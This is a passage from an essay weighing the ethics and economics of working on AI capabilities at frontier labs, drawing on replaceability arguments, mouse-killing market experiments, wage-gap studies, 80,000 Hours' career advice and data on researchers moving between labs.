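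A selfish person can accept more danger than someone concerned with humanity's survival, because a person will soon die of old age and humanity won't. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish people should take even bigger risks. Binder also concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the overall danger. For example, a technique that cut the risk from 60% to 30% might persuade a selfish leader to launch an AI they would otherwise have held back.

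Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong objections. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called its support for rapid AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström was 58 and feared that AI would kill him before he reached 65, although by Bostrom's reasoning older people generally have more to gain from speed. Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, leaving out future generations who would never live if humanity went extinct. In a reply to readers, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this was the correct view or the one he would endorse all things considered.

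Some people at the labs know the argument. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter, in *Import AI 445*. But the longevity motive applies less strongly to lab staff than to most people. Bostrom finds that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want superintelligence sooner than those who are comfortable and secure. A healthy 30-year-old with $10 million has an unusually good life to lose and can wait, though they may have elderly parents who can't.

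A more serious problem is that one employee barely changes when an AI that stops ageing arrives. Suppose that 10,000 researchers would take ten years to build it, and that each contributes equally. If one of them stays away, the AI arrives about nine hours late. A healthy adult with a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of death has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying in those nine hours. Safety work that lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million would do just as much for that person's chance of living for centuries.

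The wish to live longer therefore can't by itself explain why an ordinary researcher prefers capabilities work to safety work. It may explain why some researchers don't feel guilty about the choice, or why they oppose laws that would delay AI by years. It could be a real motive for someone who can change AI's arrival date by months, such as the head of a lab.

### Getting rich before AI replaces labour

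Money gives an ordinary researcher a stronger selfish reason to hurry. Exame reported that some researchers already fear AI will weaken their bargaining power. A more extreme fear is that AI will make nearly all human labour worthless. People who own shares or land would then live well, while everyone else would have nothing to sell and no way to catch up. Some people in the technology industry talk, half jokingly, about escaping this "permanent underclass".

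Whether savings would help depends on what happens to property as well as to jobs.

| Outcome | What savings would be worth |
|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Nothing |
| Labour loses its value, and owners keep their property | A great deal |
| Labour loses its value, and governments share the new wealth widely | Something, but few people would need them |
| Governments or AI systems seize most property | Little or nothing |
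| AI progress stalls, and people go on working | About as much as today |

Saving still makes sense for someone with a high P(doom). Someone who expects a 20% chance of extinction should value future wealth about a fifth less than someone who expects none, but they will still need money in the other 80% of cases. Savings are most valuable if labour loses its value and owners keep their property. The owners of AI companies would probably do especially well in that case, so lab equity is a kind of insurance against being replaced by AI.

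Fear of poverty is also a better selfish reason to take the job than hope of a fortune. In Jones's measure of welfare with a γ of 2, falling from average American consumption to a quarter of it ($10,000 a year) lowers a person's score from 6 to 3, while rising from the average to infinite wealth adds only one point. Someone who sees a real chance of ending up with nothing could reasonably give up a lot to avoid it.

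But this reason no longer applies once a person has enough to live on. Someone with $3 million after tax from selling shares could live on $90,000 a year at a 3% return, and returns might be much higher if AI was transforming the economy. By one estimate, about half of Anthropic's staff hold more than $10 million of equity. Those who stay once they can sell enough of it to live on must want something else, such as interesting work, status or more money.

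People can get the same insurance without doing capabilities work. Safety researchers at the labs receive equity too, and people outside the labs can buy shares in listed companies that would profit from AI, though someone on a government salary can't buy many. Capabilities researchers who fear that AI will destroy the value of their labour are, as a group, making that happen sooner, though each of them can fairly reply that it would happen at almost the same time without them.

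### Impatience and misjudged risk

People often use "short-sighted" to mean either impatient or mistaken about the risk. An impatient person knows what will happen later but cares less about it than about what happens now. A researcher who says, "I know this may kill me at 50, but I want a big house at 30," may be impatient without being mistaken about anything. Someone who misjudges the risk would regret the choice if they saw the facts correctly, so better evidence would change their mind, but not the mind of someone who is only impatient.

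Impatience can explain why people ignore a danger that is decades away. For someone who discounts the future by 5% a year, dying in 30 years counts for 23% as much as dying today. At 20% a year, which is extreme, it counts for less than 0.5% as much.

These figures are very different if the danger is close. At a discount rate of 5%, death in three years would count for 86% as much as death today, and even at 20% it would count for 58%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction from AI within a decade, which is a little over 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Bostrom gives the yearly death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries as 0.05% to 0.08%. If Hubinger is right, a young engineer's yearly risk of dying from AI is at least 13 times the risk from all other causes combined.

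Impatience is also a weak excuse for people who choose a job for its equity. Most Anthropic stock awards vest over four years, so these people evidently care what happens to them four years from now, and they can't consistently dismiss a catastrophe in three years as too far away to matter.

In Bostrom's calculations, people who discount the future heavily should usually want superintelligence later, because they would lose their next few years if it killed them and care little about the extra centuries they would gain if it went well. They should want it sooner, however, if life afterwards would be sufficiently better than life now.

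An engineer has more to fear if the catastrophe is near, but is no more able to prevent it. If taking the job raises the risk by one in a million, that added risk still costs the engineer about $6.50, whether the catastrophe comes in three years or thirty. Short timelines therefore don't show that a selfish engineer should quit, though they do make some behaviour harder to understand. A selfish person who expected to die within three years would ask for cash instead of shares, stop paying into a pension and take long holidays. An engineer who works hard for stock that vests over four years may love the work, but probably expects to live long enough to sell the stock.

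## Is it wrong to take the job if someone else would, or if it can do good?

People who do capabilities work often deny that they are trading other people's safety for money. They say that someone else would do the work anyway, that a careful person can improve a lab from the inside, that the job teaches skills they will later use for safety, or that they will give the money away. Replacement, influence and skills affect *p*, how much turning down the job would reduce the risk. They could even make *p* negative, so that turning down the job would increase the risk. Donations don't change *p*, but they save other lives, which the donor can weigh against the risk.

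### "Someone else would do it anyway"

A frontier lab may have many qualified applicants for one job. If the best of them turns it down, the lab hires the next, who does much the same work. *Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person declined it. If *r* is the share of the work that others would do anyway, refusing the job lowers the risk by

(1 − r) × the risk that the work adds.

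Suppose the work adds one in a million to the probability of extinction. With an *r* of 90%, refusing it lowers that probability by only one in 10 million.

80,000 Hours thinks it is a fairly weak argument that someone else would take the job anyway. A lab that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest the labs can't find enough good people. If so, a new recruit adds to the number of researchers instead of taking a place someone else would have filled.

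The replacement may also leave another AI job vacant. If OpenAI fills the post with an engineer from Google DeepMind, DeepMind has a vacancy, which it may fill from a start-up. The chain of vacancies ends when someone joins who would otherwise have worked outside AI, or when an employer leaves a post empty. If the danger comes from the field as a whole, the effect of turning down the job depends on how many researchers the field loses.

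Economists have a simple formula for this. When one person withdraws, pay rises slightly, so employers hire fewer people and the field attracts some new ones. Let *D* be the percentage by which employers cut hiring when pay rises by 1%, and *S* the percentage by which the supply of able researchers grows. For each person who refuses, the field loses

D ÷ (D + S)

researchers. If *D* and *S* are equal, it loses half a researcher. If supply responds only a quarter as strongly as demand, it loses 0.8 of one, and if supply responds four times as strongly, 0.2. There seem to be no good estimates of either number for frontier AI research. Meta's offers of several hundred million dollars suggest that higher pay creates few new top researchers in the short run, so those people are probably hard to replace. A junior engineer is probably easier to replace.

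Anyone who excuses capabilities work on the grounds that someone else would do it should apply the same reasoning to safety work. If a hundred people could do an alignment job equally well, the person who gets it can't claim credit for everything they achieve there.

An anonymous expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* gave a related reason not to worry much about one person's effect. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would increase the number by only 1/6,000. But a small share of an enormous harm can still be large. If the whole field's work adds ten percentage points to the risk of extinction, each person's equal share is 1 in 60,000, or about 133,000 expected deaths. Someone who was 90% replaceable would still account for about 13,000 of them. The expert also believed that faster progress does little to reduce safety, and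 the argument depends much more on that belief than on the size of the fraction.

Some people think it is wrong to do harmful work even if refusing would change nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but badly needs a job. A weapons laboratory will hire him, and if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. A person who cares only about consequences would say George should obviously accept. Williams thought this ignored people's special responsibility for their own actions. 80,000 Hours likewise sees a strong common-sense case against doing work one believes is harmful overall, even if someone else would do it otherwise.

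### Experiments on killing mice for money

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when someone else may cause the harm anyway. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) let participants choose between saving a mouse's life and receiving money. When people decided alone, 45.9% were willing to kill a mouse for €10. In a market, where people made trades that killed the mouse, 75.9% were willing to. The price of a mouse's life also fell sharply when many buyers and sellers competed.

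Later researchers dispute what caused the difference, as Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman explain in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*. Falk and Szech compared a single private decision with repeated market decisions, and another team found that the difference disappeared when people repeated both kinds of decision. Prices can also fall in a competitive market without anyone becoming less moral.

A later experiment tests replaceability more directly. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, divided 252 people, mostly students, between two conditions. In one, 124 people each decided alone whether to take €10 and have a mouse gassed. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight, without seeing each other's choices. Each person could take €10 or refuse it, but if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. All the participants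 had watched a video of mice dying in this way. (Laboratories had no use for these mice and would otherwise have killed them all, as the participants learned afterwards, so the experiment saved many of them.)

Among people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, even though a group member whose choice made the difference would kill eight mice instead of one. At least one person in every group took the money, so all 128 of the groups' mice died.

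The people in groups who thought their own choice was unlikely to matter were much more likely to take the money. A purely practical participant would take it if

value of eight mice's lives × chance that one's own choice decides < €10,

which has the same form as the comparison between *b* and *p* × (*s* + *o*). From people's choices and beliefs, Falk and colleagues estimated that the average participant valued the eight lives at about €71, and that only about 9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had decided alone. About 14% seemed to refuse on principle, however little difference they thought it would make.

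Most participants overestimated their influence. Since 58.6% of people took the money, the chance that all seven other members of a group would refuse was about 0.2%, but half of the participants put it above 10%. With more accurate beliefs, even more would probably have taken the money.

In a second experiment, people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. They were again more selfish in groups, and became even more selfish when they repeated the group decision. When people chose one after another, hardly anyone gave once they knew that somebody before them had kept the money.

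Ziegler and colleagues found an even larger effect. Their participants could make trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only one unit, 16% tried to make trades that gained them very little and did comparatively large harm. When any trader could supply the whole market, so that no one person's refusal would stop a trade, 83% did. Groups made up only of people with average scruples behaved just as badly, so a few unusually selfish people don't explain the result. Participants thought such trades were about equally inappropriate in every kind of market, so the excuse that someone else would make the trade anyway affected their behaviour more than their moral judgement.

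A clear social norm may make people less likely to act on the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will." *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, a 2017 working paper, reported that people did not act on it when a social norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to when no norm existed. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) treats this only as a possibility that fits the data. There is no agreed norm against capabilities work, which some people consider an atrocity and others a great achievement, so a norm can't do much to discourage people at a lab from using the excuse.

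These experiments support the ordinary incentives explanation, because they show ordinary people doing what critics accuse lab employees of doing. They don't show that "someone else would do it" is a good excuse. Andrew Fastow, who helped hide the losses of the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it". The excuse is also weaker at a lab than in the mouse experiment, where one other person taking the money was enough to cause the whole harm, and somebody almost certainly would. A researcher who refuses a lab job probably reduces the amount of capabilities work, though by less than one person's worth.

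### Influence from the inside

Some researchers expect their capabilities work to do good. They think a responsible lab can lower the risk from AI by testing its models for dangers, setting an example for rivals and persuading governments to act, but that it can do these things well only if its models are among the best. If they are right, an engineer who makes such a lab's models more capable may be making the world safer.

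There is some evidence that labs copy each other's safety measures. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules for handling more dangerous models. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks over the following year, apparently influenced by Anthropic's. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* also reports that OpenAI employees' complaints about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments.

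Other cases are less encouraging. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. The team reportedly never got that much, several senior members resigned in spring 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Employees did show that they had power in autumn 2023, but they used it to bring back Sam Altman, the chief executive whom the board had dismissed and accused of dishonesty. He returned after they threatened to leave.

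An engineer's influence also depends on seniority. One of the anonymous experts favoured taking a very senior capabilities job to lobby for safety, but opposed taking a junior one for that purpose. Another recommended spending at least 95% of one's time doing the job well, because managers listen more to criticism from their best staff. But the better the engineer does the job, the more capable the models become, so a few hours of criticism a month would have to reduce the risk by more than the rest of the work increases it. 80,000 Hours says that wanting to change a company's culture shouldn't be a major reason for joining it.

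People can also mistake loyalty to their own side for a moral argument. When members of Parliament wanted to suspend British arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016, Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries would happily sell the weapons with fewer scruples. Employees of AI labs make the same argument about their rivals. It may be true at the most careful lab, but it can't be true at every lab.

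### Skills for later

Capabilities jobs teach people how frontier models work, and safety organisations need people who know this. One expert thought that for most people early in their careers, the skills gained at a lab probably do more good than their junior work does harm. The expert made an exception for jobs such as fundraising and publicity, which help a lab greatly but teach little that is useful for safety research.

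The argument gets weaker the closer powerful AI is. Suppose someone can start safety work now or spend three years on capabilities first. If powerful AI is 20 years away, the detour leaves 17 years for safety work instead of 20, so the training must make the person about 18% more effective to make up for the lost time. If powerful AI is five years away, the detour leaves two years instead of five, and the training must make them two and a half times as effective. This calculation ignores any harm they do while working on capabilities and anything they would have learned in a safety job.

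People may also never switch to safety work. Their pay and status rise, their friends work at the lab, and they may come to think the danger is exaggerated. The expert who recommended labs to junior people warned that some keep getting promoted and never get round to safety work. Another expert advised people who take such jobs to stay friends with people who worry about AI risk and to keep reading research about it.

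Some people do leave and use what they learned. 80,000 Hours names Jade Leung, who went from OpenAI to become chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast about advanced AI. But Leung led governance work and Kokotajlo was a policy researcher, so their careers are better evidence for taking a policy job at a lab than for doing capabilities work there. Government institutes and nonprofits now offer many more ways to learn the same skills than they did a few years ago.

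### Giving the money away

A well-paid engineer can save many lives by donating. Suppose an early Anthropic employee has $10 million of vested shares and pledges half. With the company's three-for-one match, charities get $20 million. At $5,000 per life, a typical GiveWell figure, that would save about 4,000 lives.

The 4,000 lives the donation saves equal the expected deaths from a one-in-2-million increase in the risk of extinction. If the engineer's work raises that risk by one in a million, it causes 8,000 expected deaths, twice as many as the donation prevents. If others would have done 90% of the work anyway, the engineer adds only 800 expected deaths, and the donation saves five times that many lives. Replaceability makes the case for taking the job and donating much stronger, especially as the person who would otherwise have had the job might have given nothing.

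Many people would reject this reasoning because they think it is wrong to endanger some people in order to help others, even if the good outweighs the harm. The people the engineer endangers have also not agreed to the exchange. An engineer who donates to AI safety can at least say that the money reduces the same danger the job increases, but nobody knows by how much.

Carlsmith guessed that many effective altruists should be glad, on balance, that various Anthropic employees accepted their equity, though he said this depended on how much the employees gave and to whom. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep that promise, the money could pay for a lot of good work, and it would be hard to claim that they started the company only to get rich. But they would still be extremely rich with the remaining 20%, and a pledge to donate doesn't make the company's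 models safer.

Donations can also make critics less independent. If safety organisations come to depend on gifts of Anthropic shares, they will have a reason to hope the company does well and to be polite about it.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours has probably influenced more people facing this choice than any other careers adviser. It has surveyed experts three times. For the survey on capabilities work, it asked 22 people it considered especially well informed, and it published the 11 replies in full.

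They disagreed about almost everything. Three were broadly relaxed about capabilities jobs, arguing that one person adds little and the benefits can easily outweigh that. Three others were firmly opposed, and one of them called it extremely irresponsible to speed up AI to give safety researchers better models to study or to help a friendlier lab win. The rest thought it depended on the project, the person or how openly the lab published its results. One of these wanted people to avoid work that removes a major obstacle to human-level AI, such as making the largest models more efficient to train, but told students not to worry because their projects rarely matter that much.

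These answers show that people who know the subject and take the danger seriously can reach opposite conclusions about the same job. But we can't infer from the split what most experts think, because 80,000 Hours chose the experts for their range of views and the answers date from 2023 or earlier.

80,000 Hours' verdict on working at a frontier lab is "it's complicated". It thinks some safety, security and policy jobs at the labs are among the best ways to reduce the risk, but advises people to avoid most other jobs there, including engineering, sales and fundraising, unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't do work whose main effect is to bring very powerful AI closer while nobody knows how to make it safe.

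It allows exceptions to this rule. Building larger models probably speeds up AI more than adapting existing ones for customers does. Slowing down now could also make progress more sudden later, because computing power would keep accumulating in the meantime and researchers would have less time to study models only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. 80,000 Hours tells people who join a lab to keep friends and savings outside it and to be ready to quit.

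The 80,000 Hours job board follows the same policy. In August 2026 it listed 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy or security. The board used to be less strict, and critics complained that it advertised product and technical support jobs at the labs as work on the world's most pressing problems.

80,000 Hours discloses a possible conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't prove that the advice is biased, and telling people to avoid most jobs at Anthropic hardly serves the company's interests.

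### Whether safety-minded people have made things worse

Some critics think that even safety jobs at the labs do harm. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no lab has a workable plan for controlling AI smarter than people and that one more researcher won't change this. Even a researcher who found something important might have signed an agreement not to share it outside the company.

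Critics also say that safety staff help the labs recruit. An idealistic engineer who would never join a reckless company may join one with a respected alignment team, then spend years making models more capable. Anthropic wants even its pretraining engineers to care about safety, so it evidently expects its reputation to appeal to people who do. Safety jobs at the labs also attract researchers who might otherwise have become independent critics at universities or advised governments.

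One reply is that labs would be more dangerous without safety staff, who can find faults before a model's release, talk to capabilities researchers every day and warn the public if the company hides something. Whether this outweighs their help with recruitment depends on how often they change what a lab does. A safety team that can delay a dangerous model may be worth a few extra recruits, but one that managers always overrule mostly helps the company's image.

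The history of Anthropic's founders is the critics' best example. Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 advanced chips at once, when people considered a few dozen a lot. He meant to get ahead of less careful rivals, hold back the model and use the time to make it safe. In 2020 he and several other future Anthropic founders published a paper on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters.

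GPT-3 gave OpenAI a lead, but it also showed other companies what to build. DeepMind put more resources into large language models, and interest grew at Google, Meta and Chinese companies. Amodei and his colleagues expected someone else to build such a model soon if they didn't. The critics answer that Google had invented the underlying design and had plenty of money, yet its leaders didn't make large language models a priority until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

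If the critics are right, a few people who cared about safety made the present race start earlier, perhaps by years. Nobody can know how long others would have taken to start it, and at least one of these critics admits their case is deliberately one-sided. The example also has little bearing on an ordinary engineer, who can't decide how many chips a company uses. But it is a serious warning to anyone senior who plans to make AI safer by building it first.

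### Who deserves blame

Some critics want society to treat people who work on advanced AI as it treats people who work for tobacco companies, or worse. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, or a century of tobacco deaths. These critics say that lab employees can't plead ignorance, because their own chief executives have talked about the danger for years. (Whether stigma would change anyone's behaviour is a separate matter.)

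A capabilities researcher at Anthropic replied to the critics in an online discussion. He thought that people at the labs range from the deeply principled to unremarkable people who tell themselves a vague story about doing good. He argued that most of them do not expect the harm that the critics predict, so taking the job shows less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, even if the results are far worse. He said he works on capabilities because he thinks this reduces the risk of extinction on balance, though he put the chance that it is a terrible and immensely harmful mistake at about 25%. He thought doing the same work at other labs was probably quite bad.

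Whether he should do the work depends on how much it could help or harm, as well as on the 25% chance that he is wrong. If it lowers the risk when he is right and raises it when he is wrong, he helps on average as long as the possible increase is less than three times the possible reduction. If the mistake would be immensely harmful and the benefit modest, a 25% chance of error is far too high. He is also risking the lives of other people, most of whom have never heard of him.

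He did accept that many lab employees may be negligent or wilfully ignorant, and called their failure to consider the arguments seriously a stain on their character. But he thought most people would fail in the same way. A critic answered that most people are never in that position, because their jobs don't give them so much power over others. The critic argued that someone able enough to get such a job has a duty to find out what it does.

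The critic is right that common failings can still be serious. Many drivers look at their phones, and we still blame a driver who kills someone while doing so. How carefully people should check whether their actions are harmful depends on how much harm they might do and how easily they can find out. Lab researchers should check especially carefully, because their work could do enormous harm and they can understand the technical arguments better than almost anyone.

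Critics and defenders often misunderstand each other because "evil" can describe an act, its results or a person's character. A person can do enormous harm without meaning to, or be selfish and do no harm. We can't tell from someone's choice of employer alone which of the following verdicts fits.

| Verdict | What the person believes | Facts that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | The job puts others in appreciable danger and does no comparable good | They admit this in private, and stay although they could do harmless work for only slightly less money |
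| Negligence | The job is harmless or helpful, but they have hardly checked | They have heard serious warnings and never looked into them, or they avoid anyone who might change their mind |
| Honest error | The job is harmless or helpful, and they have checked with care | They sought out the best criticism and said in advance what would make them quit, but were wrong |
| No fault | The same as in honest error | They checked with care and the work really does lower the risk, or adds none |

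The hardest person to judge is one who takes the job for a large amount of money, believing that it adds a tiny risk. Adding one in a million to the risk of extinction causes 8,000 expected deaths. Drivers also impose small risks on strangers, and nobody calls them selfish, but a lifetime of careful driving causes far less than one expected death. Someone who accepts the 8,000 figure and takes the job anyway is knowingly doing something very harmful, even if many ordinary people would do the same. If they have never tried to estimate the harm, they are more likely to be negligent than selfish.

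Honest error is probably rarer than lab employees would like to think, because it requires more than sincerity. A researcher who claims it as a defence should be able to name the strongest argument against their work, explain why that argument is wrong, and describe an event that would make them resign. The Anthropic researcher went further than most by publicly giving a 25% chance that his work is a terrible mistake. His defence would be stronger if he also said what evidence would raise that figure enough to make him stop.

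## What do researchers' actual job choices show?

Anyone can say they care about AI safety, so the pay researchers give up to work on it is better evidence of how much they care. Studies of other occupations give an idea of how large a sacrifice in pay is ordinary.

### Pay cuts in other fields

Biologists who take jobs in companies often want to keep publishing their research, which some employers allow more freely than others. Comparing different scientists' salaries doesn't show how much pay they give up for this freedom, because the best scientists get better offers of every kind. Suppose a top scientist is offered $100,000 by a company that forbids publishing and $80,000 by one that allows it, while an average scientist is offered $75,000 and $60,000. If the top scientist takes the job that allows publishing and the average scientist takes the one that doesn't, the job with publishing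 seems to pay $5,000 more, even though each of them was offered 20% less for it.

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing the job offers each postdoctoral biologist had received before accepting one. Offers with more scientific freedom came with lower pay, even when Stern left out university jobs, but this result depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

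These biologists gave up money for something that they enjoyed and that helped their careers. A safety researcher who leaves a lab for a university may be doing the same, so a pay cut alone doesn't prove concern for strangers.

In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) studied how pay relates to an industry's environmental sustainability, a feature of jobs that mainly benefits other people. They asked 300 people online to rate the sustainability of 95 industries, then examined private-sector pay in Sweden from 2001 to 2017. They compared workers in the same narrow occupation and year, such as an accountant at a railway and an accountant at a mine. Their main analysis covered men because military enlistment tests provided a measure of men's abilities.

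| Comparison | How much less the more sustainable employers paid |
|---|---|
| Similar workers across the whole workforce | About 8% |
| Only occupations that exist in nearly every industry | About 13% |
| Workers who had been in both kinds of industry | About 5% |
| Firms with the best environmental ratings, against others in the same industry | About 4% |

Shorter hours and faster promotion don't seem to explain the gap. People in sustainable industries did not work less, and a substantial gap remained even after ten years with an employer.

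The evidence on green jobs is mixed. Godøy and Isaksen, in *A green wage premium?*, found that green firms paid extra, apparently because profitable and innovative firms share some of their income with staff. The premium at high-carbon firms was about twice as large, but a rich employer can still offer both good pay and a good cause, as the AI labs do.

Some people also demand extra pay for work they think is wrong. For *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) asked students and a sample of the Swiss public how immoral various industries were, including some the researchers expected people to disapprove of, such as weapons manufacturing, tobacco wholesaling and lending. They then compared the answers with wages from 2010 to 2016. Otherwise similar workers earned 7.4% to 14.8% more when their industry's perceived immorality was one standard deviation (a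 measure of how much ratings typically vary) higher, depending on which industries the researchers included and who rated them.

These industries may differ from others in ways unrelated to morality, so Schneider and colleagues also created small labour markets in a laboratory. They first tested the honesty of 240 participants, who could earn more by lying about a die roll at the expense of another person and of malaria treatment for children. About 27% lied, and the researchers classed the rest as moral.

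Groups of six then competed for jobs over 15 rounds. In some groups the job was to give a stranger harmless advice. In the others it was to recommend an option that would lose the stranger money and deprive a child of a malaria treatment, while claiming it would save the most children. After each round everyone saw the others' photographs and who had taken the work.

Nearly everyone sought the harmless job. In the groups offered the harmful job, the moral participants asked for it 62% of the time and the others 91%. About a fifth of the moral participants never asked for it, although they could have requested up to 50 francs a round, 17 times the normal wage for the harmless job. Because so many participants avoided the harmful job, it paid about 2.60 francs more than the harmless one, or nearly twice as much.

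Yet most of the people who did the harmful job were moral by the researchers' test. In a typical round, half of the moral participants got work, compared with about three-quarters of the others. But there were many more moral participants, so they made up roughly 63% of those hired. A harmful industry can therefore attract unscrupulous people and still consist mostly of people who behave decently elsewhere.

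A second experiment tested whether people avoid harmful work even when refusing it doesn't prevent the harm. The job now involved spreading a false claim about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Computerized workers filled any jobs that people turned down, but someone who took the job could pay a little to reduce the amount moved. A person who cared only about results should therefore have wanted the job, to limit the damage. Moral participants still tended to avoid it, apparently because they disliked taking part in the harm.

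In the mouse experiments, by contrast, people were more willing to do harm when someone else would probably do it anyway. The results may differ because choices in the mouse experiments were private, whereas Schneider's participants knew that others would learn what job they had taken.

### What an ordinary sacrifice would mean in AI

Suppose a researcher earns $2 million a year in salary and stock at a frontier lab. A pay cut of 5% to 15%, in line with the Swedish and Swiss figures, would be $100,000 to $300,000 a year. Accepting a cut of that size might well be enough to move to safety work at the same lab. Taking a job at the UK AI Security Institute that pays $180,000 would mean a 91% cut.

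If AI researchers cared about safety as much as other people seem to care about clean or respectable work, many would probably prefer safety jobs inside the labs, but few would leave for a government institute. Staying at a lab is therefore weak evidence of unusual selfishness. Turning down an equally interesting safety job at the same lab that paid slightly less would be much stronger evidence, at least if the researcher thought their current work was dangerous.

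These percentages are market prices, so they don't show what the most committed people would accept. If there are 100 green jobs and 300 people would take them at a 10% pay cut, employers can fill every job at that cut. The pay data then won't show that some of the 300 would have accepted a 40% cut. The most committed AI safety researchers may also be willing to give up far more than 15%.

AI researchers may also differ from Swedish workers because they are richer. Someone who loses $300,000 out of $2 million can still afford nearly everything they want, but losing $6,000 out of $40,000 may force a person to move house. Someone who thinks their employer could cause human extinction should also be willing to give up more pay than someone who dislikes their employer's carbon emissions.

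If most recruits thought capabilities work was wrong, labs would probably have to pay more for it than for safety work. There is little sign of this at Anthropic, where advertised salaries for both kinds of job start at the same figure. Applicants either don't think capabilities work is wrong or don't mind much that it is. People who do mind may never apply, and a lab can do without them if enough others want the job.

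### Moves between labs

The best-known figures on where AI researchers move seem to favour Anthropic, the company with the stronger reputation for safety. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic also kept 80% of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

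Either conscience or money could explain why engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic was younger and smaller, so its shares had more room to grow, and an engineer who cared only about money might well have preferred them.

Company size can also produce a lopsided ratio. Suppose OpenAI had 2,000 engineers and Anthropic 500, and 2% of each group moved to the other company. Forty people would go to Anthropic and ten to OpenAI, a ratio of four to one, even though neither company was more attractive. SignalFire itself thought some movement to a fashionable start-up was to be expected, especially from DeepMind, which had a larger and longer-serving staff.

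SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success to autonomy, flexible working, career paths that don't force people into management, and the popularity of Claude among programmers. An engineer could value all of these without caring about safety. Fortune (2025) reports that rival companies were also using strict non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a competitor for a time, so some people who wanted to move may have been unable to.

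High retention doesn't prove devotion to a mission either. An employee whose stock vests over four years has a good reason to stay for more than two. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* lists Netflix, which few people join for its mission, as a leader in keeping engineers, along with Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon.

That later research also suggests that OpenAI was not short of recruits. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic hired 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. These figures mostly reflect how fast the companies were growing, and they don't show where departing engineers went. SignalFire used LinkedIn profiles, which can be incomplete or out of date.

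In two of the most prominent moves of 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Meta recruited stars at great expense, and several soon left, some for OpenAI. Some researchers wanted to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies went public.

Stern's method could help show whether researchers choose jobs for the mission or the money. Many AI researchers receive several offers, so they could report the pay, equity, computing power and type of work in each one, accepted or declined. If a researcher repeatedly turned down better-paid capabilities jobs for safety work with similar colleagues and computing power, their values would be the most likely explanation. Anthropic's IPO provides another test. Its shares can hardly repeat their early growth,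 so if the hope of such gains drew people from OpenAI, fewer should move to Anthropic now.

A move from OpenAI to Anthropic may not reduce capabilities work, because an engineer can train larger models at either company. Such moves may show that people trust one company more than the other, but not whether they would stop building powerful AI.

### Newcomers who choose safety

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, provides better evidence about the choice between safety and capabilities. By its own count in 2025, about 80% of the alumni who had finished before that year worked on AI safety. About 10% worked on capabilities, only a few of them at frontier labs. Of those in safety, about a third worked at nonprofits and a little over a quarter at companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The rest were mostly academics, independent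 researchers or government staff.

Many of these alumni have skills that capabilities teams want, so some who work at nonprofits have probably given up a lot of money. But not all of them could have got a job at a frontier lab.

MATS alumni are also far from typical, because they already wanted to work on safety when they applied. The 80% figure shows that most of them kept to their plan, not that most AI researchers would choose safety if trained for it. A fairer test would compare people MATS only just accepted with those it only just rejected. If many in the rejected group went into capabilities work, a lack of places may explain some choices better than selfishness does.

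### Amodei's worry about money

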